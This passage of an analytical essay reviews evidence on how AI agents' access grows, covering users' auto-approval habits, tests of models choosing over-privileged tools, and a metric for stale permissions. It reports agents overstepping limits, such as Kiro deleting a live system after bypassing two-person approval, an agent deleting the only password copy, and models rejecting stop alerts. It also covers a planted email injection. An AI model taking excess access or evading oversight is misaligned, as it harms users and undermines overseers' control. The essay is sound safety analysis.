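Publishers can change an agent's tools without telling its users, but the conference company's agent got its permissions because people agreed to each one. The best evidence on whether people agree to more over time comes from Claude Code, whose heavier users let the agent do more without asking for approval. But Anthropic pooled many users' sessions, so its figures can't show how much any one person's settings changed.

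### More automatic approval and more interruptions

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic grouped Claude Code sessions by the user's number of previous sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Like an allow rule, full automatic approval lets the agent do more unattended without giving it a new tool.

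More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops). Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

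Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let more than nine in ten turns run without interrupting. The apparent reasons for the interruptions are a bigger problem for Anthropic's reading. Anthropic had Claude infer these reasons from the sessions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is that the agent was about to use access it shouldn't. The list is incomplete, and some "corrections" may have been about access, but most interruptions seem to have been attempts to steer the work.

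Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, most of whom used several companies' agents. About a third said they intervened when an agent was about to run a risky command (34%) or change files it shouldn't touch (35%), while 65% did so when it misunderstood the task. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve requests without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. The survey relies on self-reports from a single point in time, but it gives little support to the idea that experienced users replace one kind of supervision with another.

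Anthropic also measured how long the agent worked without stopping. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic cites these longest turns as evidence of a deployment overhang. It suggests that they shortened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Neither explanation involves a loss of trust in the agent, and the earlier rise could also have happened without users trusting it more.

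### Allow rules that cover almost everything

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had saved an allow rule for shell commands, according to figures Anthropic published in August, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% have rules for interpreters, which are programs that run code in languages such as Python. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" is almost as broad as one that allows everything, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs.

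The 5% and 43% are more naturally read as shares of all active users, in which case about 97% of the people with a rule have one that permits nearly any command. If they are shares of the people with a rule, the figure is about half. Either way, many users who set out to skip some prompts have given the agent nearly free use of the computer. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

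Some users of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also give it broad permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed all commands starting with "python". One settings file always allowed the agent to launch a second copy of Codex that had its restrictions turned off. This shows that the habit isn't limited to Claude Code, but the paper gives no percentages or trend, so it doesn't show whether the habit is growing.

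People may add such rules because they trust the agent or because they are tired of prompts. In February, Anthropic wrote of accumulating trust, but its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that many users set up blanket rules for convenience, and that frequent prompts lead people to stop paying close attention. The agent ends up with the same access either way, but only trust supports the argument for delegation.

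### The same users or different ones?

Automatic approval could be more common among experienced users even if nobody changed a setting. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically from the first day, and the other 80 never do. If 10 of the 20 and 15 of the 80 continue for 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically would be 20% among beginners and 40% among experienced users.

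This concern is realistic because few people could have reached 750 sessions. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026 and compared only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day and probably differed from the typical beginner from the start.

The growth in allow rules has the same problem. Imagine 1,000 active users, 450 of whom have a rule. The share would rise from 45% to 50% in any of these cases:

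- 50 existing users add their first rule.
- 100 new users arrive and quickly add a rule, making 550 out of 1,100.
- 100 users without a rule stop using the product, leaving 450 out of 900.

In the last case, no agent has gained any access. The explanation is probably a mixture, and new users who haven't yet made a rule would lower the share. Growth among continuing users could therefore be faster or slower than five points every five weeks.

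We know that the users of these products have changed a lot. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of individual Codex users who weren't developers multiplied 137 times between August 2025 and early June 2026. Changes in who uses an agent can matter more than changes in what they use it for. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. (Neither explained the remaining 70%.)

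The work people give agents has also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. An agent that runs live software generally needs more access than one that fixes a bug, so some of the growth in access may reflect this change in work. We can't tell from this study either whether individual users changed, because it has fewer than two sessions per person on average.

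Cohort data, which follow the same people from the day they sign up, would separate these explanations. Anthropic can link a user's sessions, so it could probably make at least the first two of these comparisons already:

1. **Look back at the heavy users.** If people who reached 750 sessions already approved everything automatically in 40% of their first 50, experience didn't change them. If they started at 20%, it probably did.
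2. **Compare people who joined in different months after the same number of sessions.** If later arrivals are more permissive at session 50, then the product, the models or the kind of person signing up has changed.
3. **Record every rule that each user adds or deletes, including users who later leave.** This would give the rate of accumulation directly, which a share of users with at least one rule can't do.

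I expect such data to show some real growth. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so everyone started by letting it do little unattended and could mostly only let it do more. Anthropic notes that part of the increase may reflect people adjusting the product to preferences they already had. If someone always wanted fewer prompts but took a month to find the setting, the agent can now do more unattended even though they don't trust it more.

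*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing evidence about change within individuals. It reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time. Two interviewees also said they became more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with particular agents or models. Salerno and colleagues think the 33.6% is probably too low because people were reporting on themselves. But they give no figure for people who became more careful, so we can't calculate a net change.

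It will now be harder to measure how access grows from a low starting point. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode a second model, a classifier, checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous, so the user sees few approval prompts. Very broad allow rules stay saved but don't apply in auto mode. Since new users now start with few prompts, a repeat of the February study might find little growth because there is less room for it. This change may have removed more human approvals than users did through months of adding rules.

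### Do people notice a dangerous request?

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. If the two figures are comparable, refusals have fallen by more than half. People may be paying less attention, or newer models may be making fewer bad requests.

Users do say no in other situations, and Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Rejecting a plan can just be a way of asking for a better one, so this doesn't mean that users should have refused many more commands. But the rejection rate fits Anthropic's finding that, in a typical session, people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Permission prompts mostly concern decisions about how to do the work, which people have largely handed over to Claude.

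Anthropic has also tested how people respond to a request they should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate is close to the 17% of phone users who looked at an app's permissions before installing it, though the tasks were very different.

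Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether that command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the beginning.

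The experiment shows that a person can approve every action and still provide very little protection, but it is less clear how well the 13.6% figure describes ordinary use. People protecting their own work may catch more, since the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Regular users may also catch less, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and because a regular user may have clicked through thousands of prompts rather than 50.

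I suspect the real figure is higher, but it would have to be several times higher for prompts to be a dependable check. Anthropic used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in a low number. It would help if someone else repeated the test on developers' own projects.

In everyday use, developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful about the actions they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as reading secret files or connecting to outside services. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, which was not significantly different from the figure for other developers. Even a full review of the finished code may not show that the agent opened a password file while working.

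### Agents outside coding

There is much less evidence about how people's behaviour changes with other kinds of agent. Anthropic's February study also examined about a million tool calls from companies that build their own agents on its models. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field had more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds, because its classifier sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't tell how long anyone had been using these agents, so the data don't show whether access grew with use.

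*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the conference company's situation. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar appointments and a trip to the airport. Seven of the 18 actions the agent attempted, such as reading bank activity to help with a travel budget, went beyond the day's goals. Some participants approved actions one at a time, some had a model review them, and others wrote rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting things.

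Salerno and colleagues, who credit the experiment to Yan, report that standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. When participants could set these rules, they mostly chose "ask", then approved most of the excessive actions themselves. They mostly withheld standing permission from the agent, but keeping the decision for themselves didn't protect them much. The simulation covered only one day, so it can't show whether they would have tired of being asked.

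Agents also make mistakes, which could slow or reverse the growth in access. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in their user study with about 200 people in the United States. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share particular data with particular tools. Their options included "always share" and "never share", which work like saved rules. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

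When the assistant made such mistakes, the proportion of people who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%. Some of this rise may be an artefact, because only five of the 20 questions contained a mistake, so people had fewer chances to choose "always share" in them. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once also rose, from 68% to about 79%, which fewer chances can't explain. People did respond to the mistakes, but they may have been refusing the unneeded data rather than losing trust in the assistant.

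Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they correctly recognised it as unnecessary. They granted lasting access, by choosing "always share", in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. If real users behave similarly, access to a calendar may grow much faster than access to a bank account.

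Mistakes that happen to other people may have less effect. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Knowing about problems is unlikely to make people careless. Heavier users probably hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

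### Old access in new work

An agent's existing access can also become more powerful when its work changes, even if no one grants it new permissions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. One is "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions or decisions that a user delegated for one purpose gradually extend into broader activities.

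Wang and colleagues placed 44 of the 695 incidents (6.3%) in this category. In 28 of the 44, the system acted largely by itself, and in the other 16 a person was involved at each step. An incident could belong to several categories, and the collection includes only failures that became public. They also checked a sample of the records their search had passed over and found that 8.2% should have been included, which implies that they missed more than 200 relevant incidents. The 44 is therefore a count of reported cases, not an estimate of how often agents overextend their authority.

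Not all of the 44 cases were permission creep. In one of the main examples, from December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud computing business assigned Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted the system it was working on in order to rebuild it, and a service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. Kiro received this access all at once, so a study of gradual growth would have found nothing unusual beforehand.

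In another incident, Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning saved copies of material from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The owners had granted no new access. A count of approvals or allow rules would have missed both incidents, so researchers also need to record when an agent's task changes and whether anyone then reconsiders its access.

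## Do AI models take more access than a task needs?

Kiro inherited its elevated access from the engineer's account. A model can also choose more access than its task needs, even when a narrower option is available. In controlled tests, researchers have found excess access in 0% to almost 90% of cases, depending partly on the model and even more on what they count.

### Seven models in charge of a Linux system

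For SysAdmin, Azarm and colleagues put seven models in charge of a simulated computer running Linux, an operating system common on servers. Each session had ten administrative tasks, with up to 25 turns per task. The researchers chose tasks that a model could complete without extra access, but where extra access might seem useful. For example, a model asked to create an account with read-only access to the system's logs might also give itself passwordless administrator rights.

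Each of the seven models did 400 tasks, for 2,800 in all. The prompts came with or without a threat to terminate a model that passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and with or without a warning that someone would check for shortcuts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the seven models, then judged every task for signs of self-preservation, growing autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment and concealment that went beyond what the task required.

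The judge flagged 51 tasks (1.8%). Two human reviewers checked all 51 and upheld 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. The threat of termination doesn't seem to have made this more common, since the judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with the threat alone and 14 of 700 with neither message.

After a correction for false alarms, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.54%. The correction assumes that the judge is equally likely to raise a false alarm about any model. The reviewers had already checked every flagged task, so Azarm and colleagues could have avoided this assumption by reporting the number of upheld cases for each model.

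Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate seems to reflect confusion. The models could see the names of upcoming tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes started the next one without its instructions, guessing what to do from the name. In one session it invented a data-processing job, installed two programs for it and wrote an unrequested script. The judge counted this as changing the environment, but the model's written reasoning gives no sign that it was preparing to keep or extend its control. Azarm and colleagues left such cases in their totals. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average corrected rate is about 0.7%.

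A company that wants to know what its agent can reach should count software installed by mistake, because it is still on the system. Such mistakes are much less informative about whether a model would hide its access or resist losing it.

Flagged behaviour was more common in long tasks, with a rate of 8.7% in tasks of 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in tasks of five or fewer. The pattern remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same task, which suggests that models overreach more when they struggle. However, unrequested work also takes turns, so the overreach may have made some tasks longer. The link with task length was significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 but not for four of the other models, and confusion may explain part of Gemini's result.

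### What the low rate leaves out

A low rate means little if the judge can't recognise power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues therefore ran a positive control, a test in which the behaviour should definitely appear. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, expand its work beyond its tasks and carry on after signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that it can detect blatant cases, but overreach may be much less obvious when a model hasn't been instructed to do it.

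The 100% also seems to refer to whole sessions, whereas the 1.8% refers to single tasks. The model's average power-seeking score was only 0.093 in the control, where it was told to seek power, compared with 0.06 without those instructions. If those scores are comparable, either the model sought power in few tasks even when told to, or the judge missed many of the tasks in which it did.

The reviewers also sampled tasks that the judge had passed, starting with 51, and found no missed cases. Azarm and colleagues then assumed there were none among all 2,749. But finding none in 51 tasks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 5.7%, or more than 150 cases. The reviewers later checked more tasks, but Azarm and colleagues don't report how many, so the real upper limit is lower by an unknown amount.

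They also adjusted the judge to ignore unnecessary use of sudo, a command that runs other commands with administrator rights, where this was standard practice. That makes sense in a search for power-seeking, since many human administrators use sudo out of habit, but it excludes one of the behaviours most relevant to measuring excess access.

The study also excludes refusals to stop from its count of power-seeking, although its definition includes evading oversight. In some tasks, the model received a message with the correct security code and an instruction to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Claude treated the alerts as attempted fraud, with some reason, because they arrived as ordinary user messages.

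SysAdmin can't show whether access grows over months. Each session was a single conversation with ten tasks in a fixed order, so a rise in access from the first task to the tenth might reflect differences between the tasks. In deployment, access builds up mainly because people approve requests for it, expand the agent's job or forget to remove old permissions, and none of this happened in SysAdmin. Azarm and colleagues recommend tests that last days or weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the rates describe an earlier generation.

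### Choosing a stronger tool when a weaker one would do

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured a narrower behavior, choosing a tool with more privilege than the task needs, and found it far more often. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, a model had a task and six tools that could each complete it, three ordinary and three with more privilege than necessary. To change an employee's manager, for example, the model could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, bypassing the system's checks. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance.

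The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the model used a stronger tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

These figures are high partly because the test made it easy to take more access than a task needed. A program that picked untried tools at random until one worked would use a stronger tool too early in 95% of scenarios. Even Qwen3-8B did better, so the models seem to have some preference for ordinary tools.

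Failures weaken that preference. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool straight away in only five scenarios, but it did so in 13 scenarios after one tool failed and in 35 after two failed. In a later, more direct test with the same scenarios, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of them when every tool worked the first time and in 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily reduce its excessive tool use. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. Harmful behaviour fell sharply in both, but excessive tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This isn't very surprising, because changing an employee's manager isn't harmful, and the training didn't teach the models which of several permitted routes to prefer.

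In this test, the stronger tools were already available, so using one gave the model no new access. The study is therefore a better measure of how models use extra access than of whether they acquire it.

### Telling models how powerful each tool is

A model might pick a stronger tool because it doesn't know which tools are stronger. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and labeled each tool with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. In other runs, they replaced the labels with instructions to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same level after a failure, or they used both the labels and the instructions.

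The labels reduced premature use of stronger tools in seven of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started at 1.5%, had almost no room to improve. But a model can delay using a stronger tool and still end up using it. The original measure doesn't count the use of a stronger tool once the model has tried each ordinary one, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second call. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger Alibaba model, show how much these uncounted cases matter.

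| What the model received | Used a stronger tool too early | Used one after trying every ordinary tool | Finished with ordinary tools only | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

Labels alone halved the premature cases, but most of the cases they prevented became delayed ones, so total use of stronger tools fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. For DeepSeek-v3.2, total use rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. The instruction prevented more escalation, probably because it told the model to retry, which was what the scenario required. Even with both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

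Irrelevant labels showing each tool's response time didn't reduce premature use in any model, so the effect of the privilege labels isn't just due to extra text. In a smaller test with two models, the privilege labels still worked fairly well when the researchers replaced 30% of their values with random numbers. This helps companies that can't label every tool perfectly. But a dishonest publisher could steer a model towards a powerful tool by giving it a low value.

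Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used stronger tools, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios without extra help. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This keeps its privilege low, but a frustrated user might then give it broader access.

Training may be more effective than labels. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to treat stronger tools as a last resort, which reduced its rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a smaller model on 1,500 tasks that involved commands and connected services. In the best of three training attempts, the share of test runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. On a smaller test, that attempt completed 97.6% of runs safely and the other two about 86%, so another developer might see less improvement.

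### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also overstep by taking actions nobody requested. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested four programming agents on 500 harmless tasks, each with opportunities to go too far. In one task, the user asked for a quick tidy-up of a folder that contained two junk files, two project files and a backup of passwords for a live system. Claude Code deleted everything, including the only copy of the passwords.

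Across about 7,500 runs, agents went beyond the request 10.8% of the time on average. The product running the model mattered more than the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing. In the tests of tool choice, Sonnet was among the models least likely to pick an overly powerful tool, so a model that rarely does that can still often use ordinary tools to do things the user didn't request.

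OpenHands's caution didn't seem to reduce the share of tasks it finished. It completed 74.8% of tasks, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code. However, Qu and colleagues excluded OpenHands runs that timed out, which may have inflated its completion rate.

The rates depend heavily on wording. In 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues removed only the paragraph that spelled out what the user had authorised. Claude Code's rate rose from 0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. A test that states the limits clearly can make an agent look much safer than it would be with the vague requests people often make. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it shrank to 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 when they also varied the scenarios in other ways.

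The overall rates are probably somewhat too high. In a sample of 50 runs, a human reviewer disagreed with about a quarter of the positive verdicts. All the disagreements were about one type of scenario, which was also one of the most common sources of positive verdicts. Qu and colleagues also tested the agents with permission checks disabled, whereas in normal use a user or an automated check would stop some of the agents' actions.

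Many of the actions don't add access. Deleting a password file, for example, is damaging but slightly reduces what the agent can do. Other actions, such as collecting credentials or loosening a security setting, can let the agent do more later.

### When a model decides who gets access

Some agents set permissions for themselves, other agents or people. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 realistic programming tasks and asked them to decide in advance which files an agent should be able to read, change or run. The researchers compared the answers with human-reviewed permissions and tested whether the task still worked and whether an attack succeeded.

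Leading models often left out permissions that the task needed and also granted sensitive ones that it didn't need. Making models more cautious overall would therefore fix only the second problem and might make the first worse. Giving the models more time to reason didn't help either, and mostly made each one more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first work through the task to list everything it might need, then check each item. Among models that tended to grant too little, this raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%.

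Models can also give sub-agents more access than they need. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a task in which a main agent divides work on a land-boundary dispute among several sub-agents. Before training, the model gave the sub-agent for legal questions a whole folder of documents and three tools for reading and searching it. After training, the model gave that sub-agent one document and one tool, and the task still succeeded. This is a single example that the researchers selected, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

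The same thing has happened in real use. In the billing incident at Anthropic, an automated check stopped Claude from using a role with full administrative control for a read-only job. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude chooses a suitably narrow role, so the incident can't be turned into a rate. It is still useful evidence because the request was ordinary and wasn't designed to tempt the model.

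### Why the rates differ so much

The definition of excessive access can change the measured rate more than the choice of model does. In the runs without labels or instructions, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios, but used one too early in 18.0%. The lower figure excludes cases where the model first used a stronger tool after three temporary errors, because its definition accepts those errors as a good enough reason to use more privilege.

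Researchers also decide what access is necessary in different ways. Yang and colleagues built scenarios in which the weaker tools were always sufficient, which leaves little room to argue that the stronger ones were needed. Tu and Tu set limits for each task on actions such as reading secrets and making lasting changes. Qu and colleagues listed forbidden actions in advance, so an agent could overstep in a way that wasn't on the list without affecting its score. SysAdmin relied on a judge with the same uncertainty about the task as the model. *Aletheia* (2026) removes a permission and repeats the task to see whether it still works, though the result depends on which ways of doing the task count as acceptable.

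The studies also differ in whether they consider intent. Yang and colleagues and Qu and colleagues scored only what the agent did. Azarm and colleagues were looking for power-seeking, so they also gave the judge the model's written reasoning, partly to help it distinguish misunderstandings from deliberate attempts to gain power. The billing incident would count as excess in a test of permissions, but a SysAdmin judge might dismiss it as a mistake. Tu and Tu would count it even though the automated check stopped it, because they also record blocked attempts.

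The tests also differ widely in how much they encourage models to take excess access. Every scenario in Yang and colleagues' study contained three overly powerful tools and a failure that encouraged their use. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a careless agent would do worse than a careful one. These choices make models easier to compare, but they also mean that a 30% rate is not the share of everyday tasks in which an agent takes too much access.

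The same test can produce different rates for the same model. On the same 544 scenarios, Yang and colleagues reported 55.9% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Parkinson and colleagues reported 12.9%. Differences in how they ran the model and ordered the tools may explain the gap. A company would learn more about how its own agent behaves by testing the agent in its actual setup than by looking up the model's published score.

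### If nobody takes the access back

An agent that rarely takes more access than it needs can still accumulate a lot if that access is never removed. If an agent gained lasting, unneeded access in 1.4% of its tasks, the overall rate in SysAdmin, it would have a 76% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks, which is a working week at 20 tasks a day. But many of the SysAdmin cases probably gave the agent no useful new access. If only one in ten gave it useful access, the chance over 100 tasks would be about 13%. Both calculations assume that tasks are independent, which is unlikely for an agent that repeats similar work.

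The results on tool choice suggest a different way for agents to accumulate access. Suppose the conference company's booking service fails for ten minutes and the agent asks for an administrator login to get around the problem. The office manager approves the request, as people usually do. When the service recovers, the agent still has a login it no longer needs. *Lingering Authority* (2026) addresses this problem of stale access in coding agents.

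If the agent met one such failure a week and asked for a stronger permission a fifth of the time, it would gain about ten permissions a year, assuming each request is for something new and the manager always agrees. No study has measured how often deployed agents meet these failures or respond by asking for stronger permissions, but the example shows how temporary problems could permanently expand an agent's access.

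When an agent uses a permission unnecessarily, it can also become harder to spot that the permission isn't needed. A company might review its agent's permissions by removing those that don't appear in recent logs. If the agent had used an administrator login when an ordinary tool would have worked, the login would appear in the logs and the company would probably keep it.

The mistakes Yan and colleagues studied could make an agent's permissions accumulate even if the model grants too little as often as too much, because people notice a missing permission sooner than an unnecessary one. If a model left out one necessary permission and added one unnecessary permission for each new job, people would add the missing one, and the agent would gain an unnecessary permission with every job.

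The unrequested actions that Qu and colleagues recorded would contribute less, since many of them cause immediate damage instead of adding access. Credentials are an exception, because an agent that copies a password into its notes can keep using it until someone changes it, and a list of the agent's permissions might not show this.

The billing incident could have involved a sudden jump in access instead of slow growth. If the automated check had missed it, one request for read-only access would have created a role with control over everything, including creating more roles, while a count of permissions would have risen by only one.

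## How to calculate the access an agent no longer needs

A count of permissions also doesn't show how long an agent kept a permission after it stopped needing it. Yu and colleagues built CreepScope to measure this. They compare what an agent can access at each step of a task with what the task requires at that step, at earlier steps and at later steps.

### Excess, stale and remaining access

The calculation uses five sets of permissions:

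- Aₜ: those the agent can reach at step t, just before it acts
- Nₜ: those the task needs at step t
- Lₜ: those the task needs at step t or later
- Eₜ: those the task needed at earlier steps
- N: those the task needs at any step

In the formulas below, |X| is the number of permissions in set X, X \ Y is the set of permissions in X but not in Y, X ∩ Y is the set of permissions in both, and Σ is the sum over all steps.

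- **Total excess** = Σ |Aₜ \ Nₜ|. Yu and colleagues call this "capability-step exposure".
- **Stale access** = Σ |(Aₜ \ Lₜ) ∩ Eₜ|. The task needed these permissions earlier but won't need them again.
- **Never-required access** = Σ |Aₜ \ N|.
- **Remaining access** = the number of permissions the agent can still reach after the last step. Yu and colleagues call this "residual privilege debt".

The first three measures count an unnecessary permission once for each step the agent has it, so a permission held for five steps counts as five. The excess that remains after removing stale and never-required access is access the agent received too early.

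Suppose a task has three steps: read a file, change a configuration and send a message. These steps need permissions R, C and M respectively. Yu and colleagues compare three ways of granting these permissions.

| Scheme | Reachable at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Total excess | Stale | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant everything at the start | RCM, RCM, RCM | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Grant when needed, never remove | R, RC, RCM | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
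| Lease for each step | R, C, M | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 2, the agent needs only C. Under the first scheme it also has R, which is stale because the reading is finished, and M, which is early. Under the second scheme it also has R but doesn't yet have M.

The first two schemes have the same stale access because both keep every permission after its last use. Their total excess differs because of early access to C and M at step 1 and to M at step 2. Granting permissions later would prevent the early access, but the stale access would remain until the permissions were removed.

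Yu and colleagues use "privilege creep" more narrowly, to mean only the stale part of the access. A study of growth would flag the second scheme and miss the first, even though the agent never has more access under the second than under the first.

### Twelve longer workflows

Yu and colleagues also ran the calculation on 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps, involving storage, communication and cloud services. They added a scheme in which the agent can use every permission in its field from the start. The table gives averages, and early access is calculated by subtraction.

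| Scheme | Total excess | Stale | Never required | Early | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission in the field | 117.33 | 13 | 91.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Everything for the task at the start | 26 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Grant when needed, never remove | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Lease for each step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stale access is 13 in all three schemes that never remove access, although their total excess differs by a factor of nine. A company that moved from the first scheme to the third would cut its total excess by 89% without reducing its stale access.

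The design of the workflows guaranteed this pattern. If each of n steps needs one new permission, stale access is 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1), or n(n − 1)/2. For four, five, six and seven steps, that gives 6, 10, 15 and 21, which average exactly 13. The replay therefore confirms that the software adds correctly, but it isn't evidence of how much stale access real agents have. The formula suggests that long tasks are much worse than short ones. A task with 20 such steps would have stale access of 190, and one with 40 would have 780.

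Yu and colleagues wrote the list of permissions each step needed, and the lease scheme granted permissions from that same list, so leases scored zero by construction. A real system would have to work out what each step needs and would sometimes get it wrong. The figure of 117.33 is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on how many permissions Yu and colleagues included in each field.

No workflow needed the same permission twice, which makes stale access easier to identify than it would be in practice. If the three-step task ended by reading the file again, R would not be stale at steps 2 and 3, because the task would still need it.

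In a separate test, a small model handled email. After it had sent its last legitimate email, a planted message instructed it to send another to an outsider. The model tried to send it in all 12 runs. The email went out in all nine runs where the permission had persisted and in none of the three with leases. The repeated runs followed identical sequences, so they amount to one case, but that case shows how stale access can turn a model's mistake into harm.

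### From steps to months

CreepScope covers one task at a time, but the conference company's agent has a job that continues for months. The same sets can describe an ongoing job if each month counts as a step. At the end of each month, somebody would list what the agent can access, compare it with what the job needs, and record gains and losses separately, so that gaining one permission and losing another doesn't look like no change.

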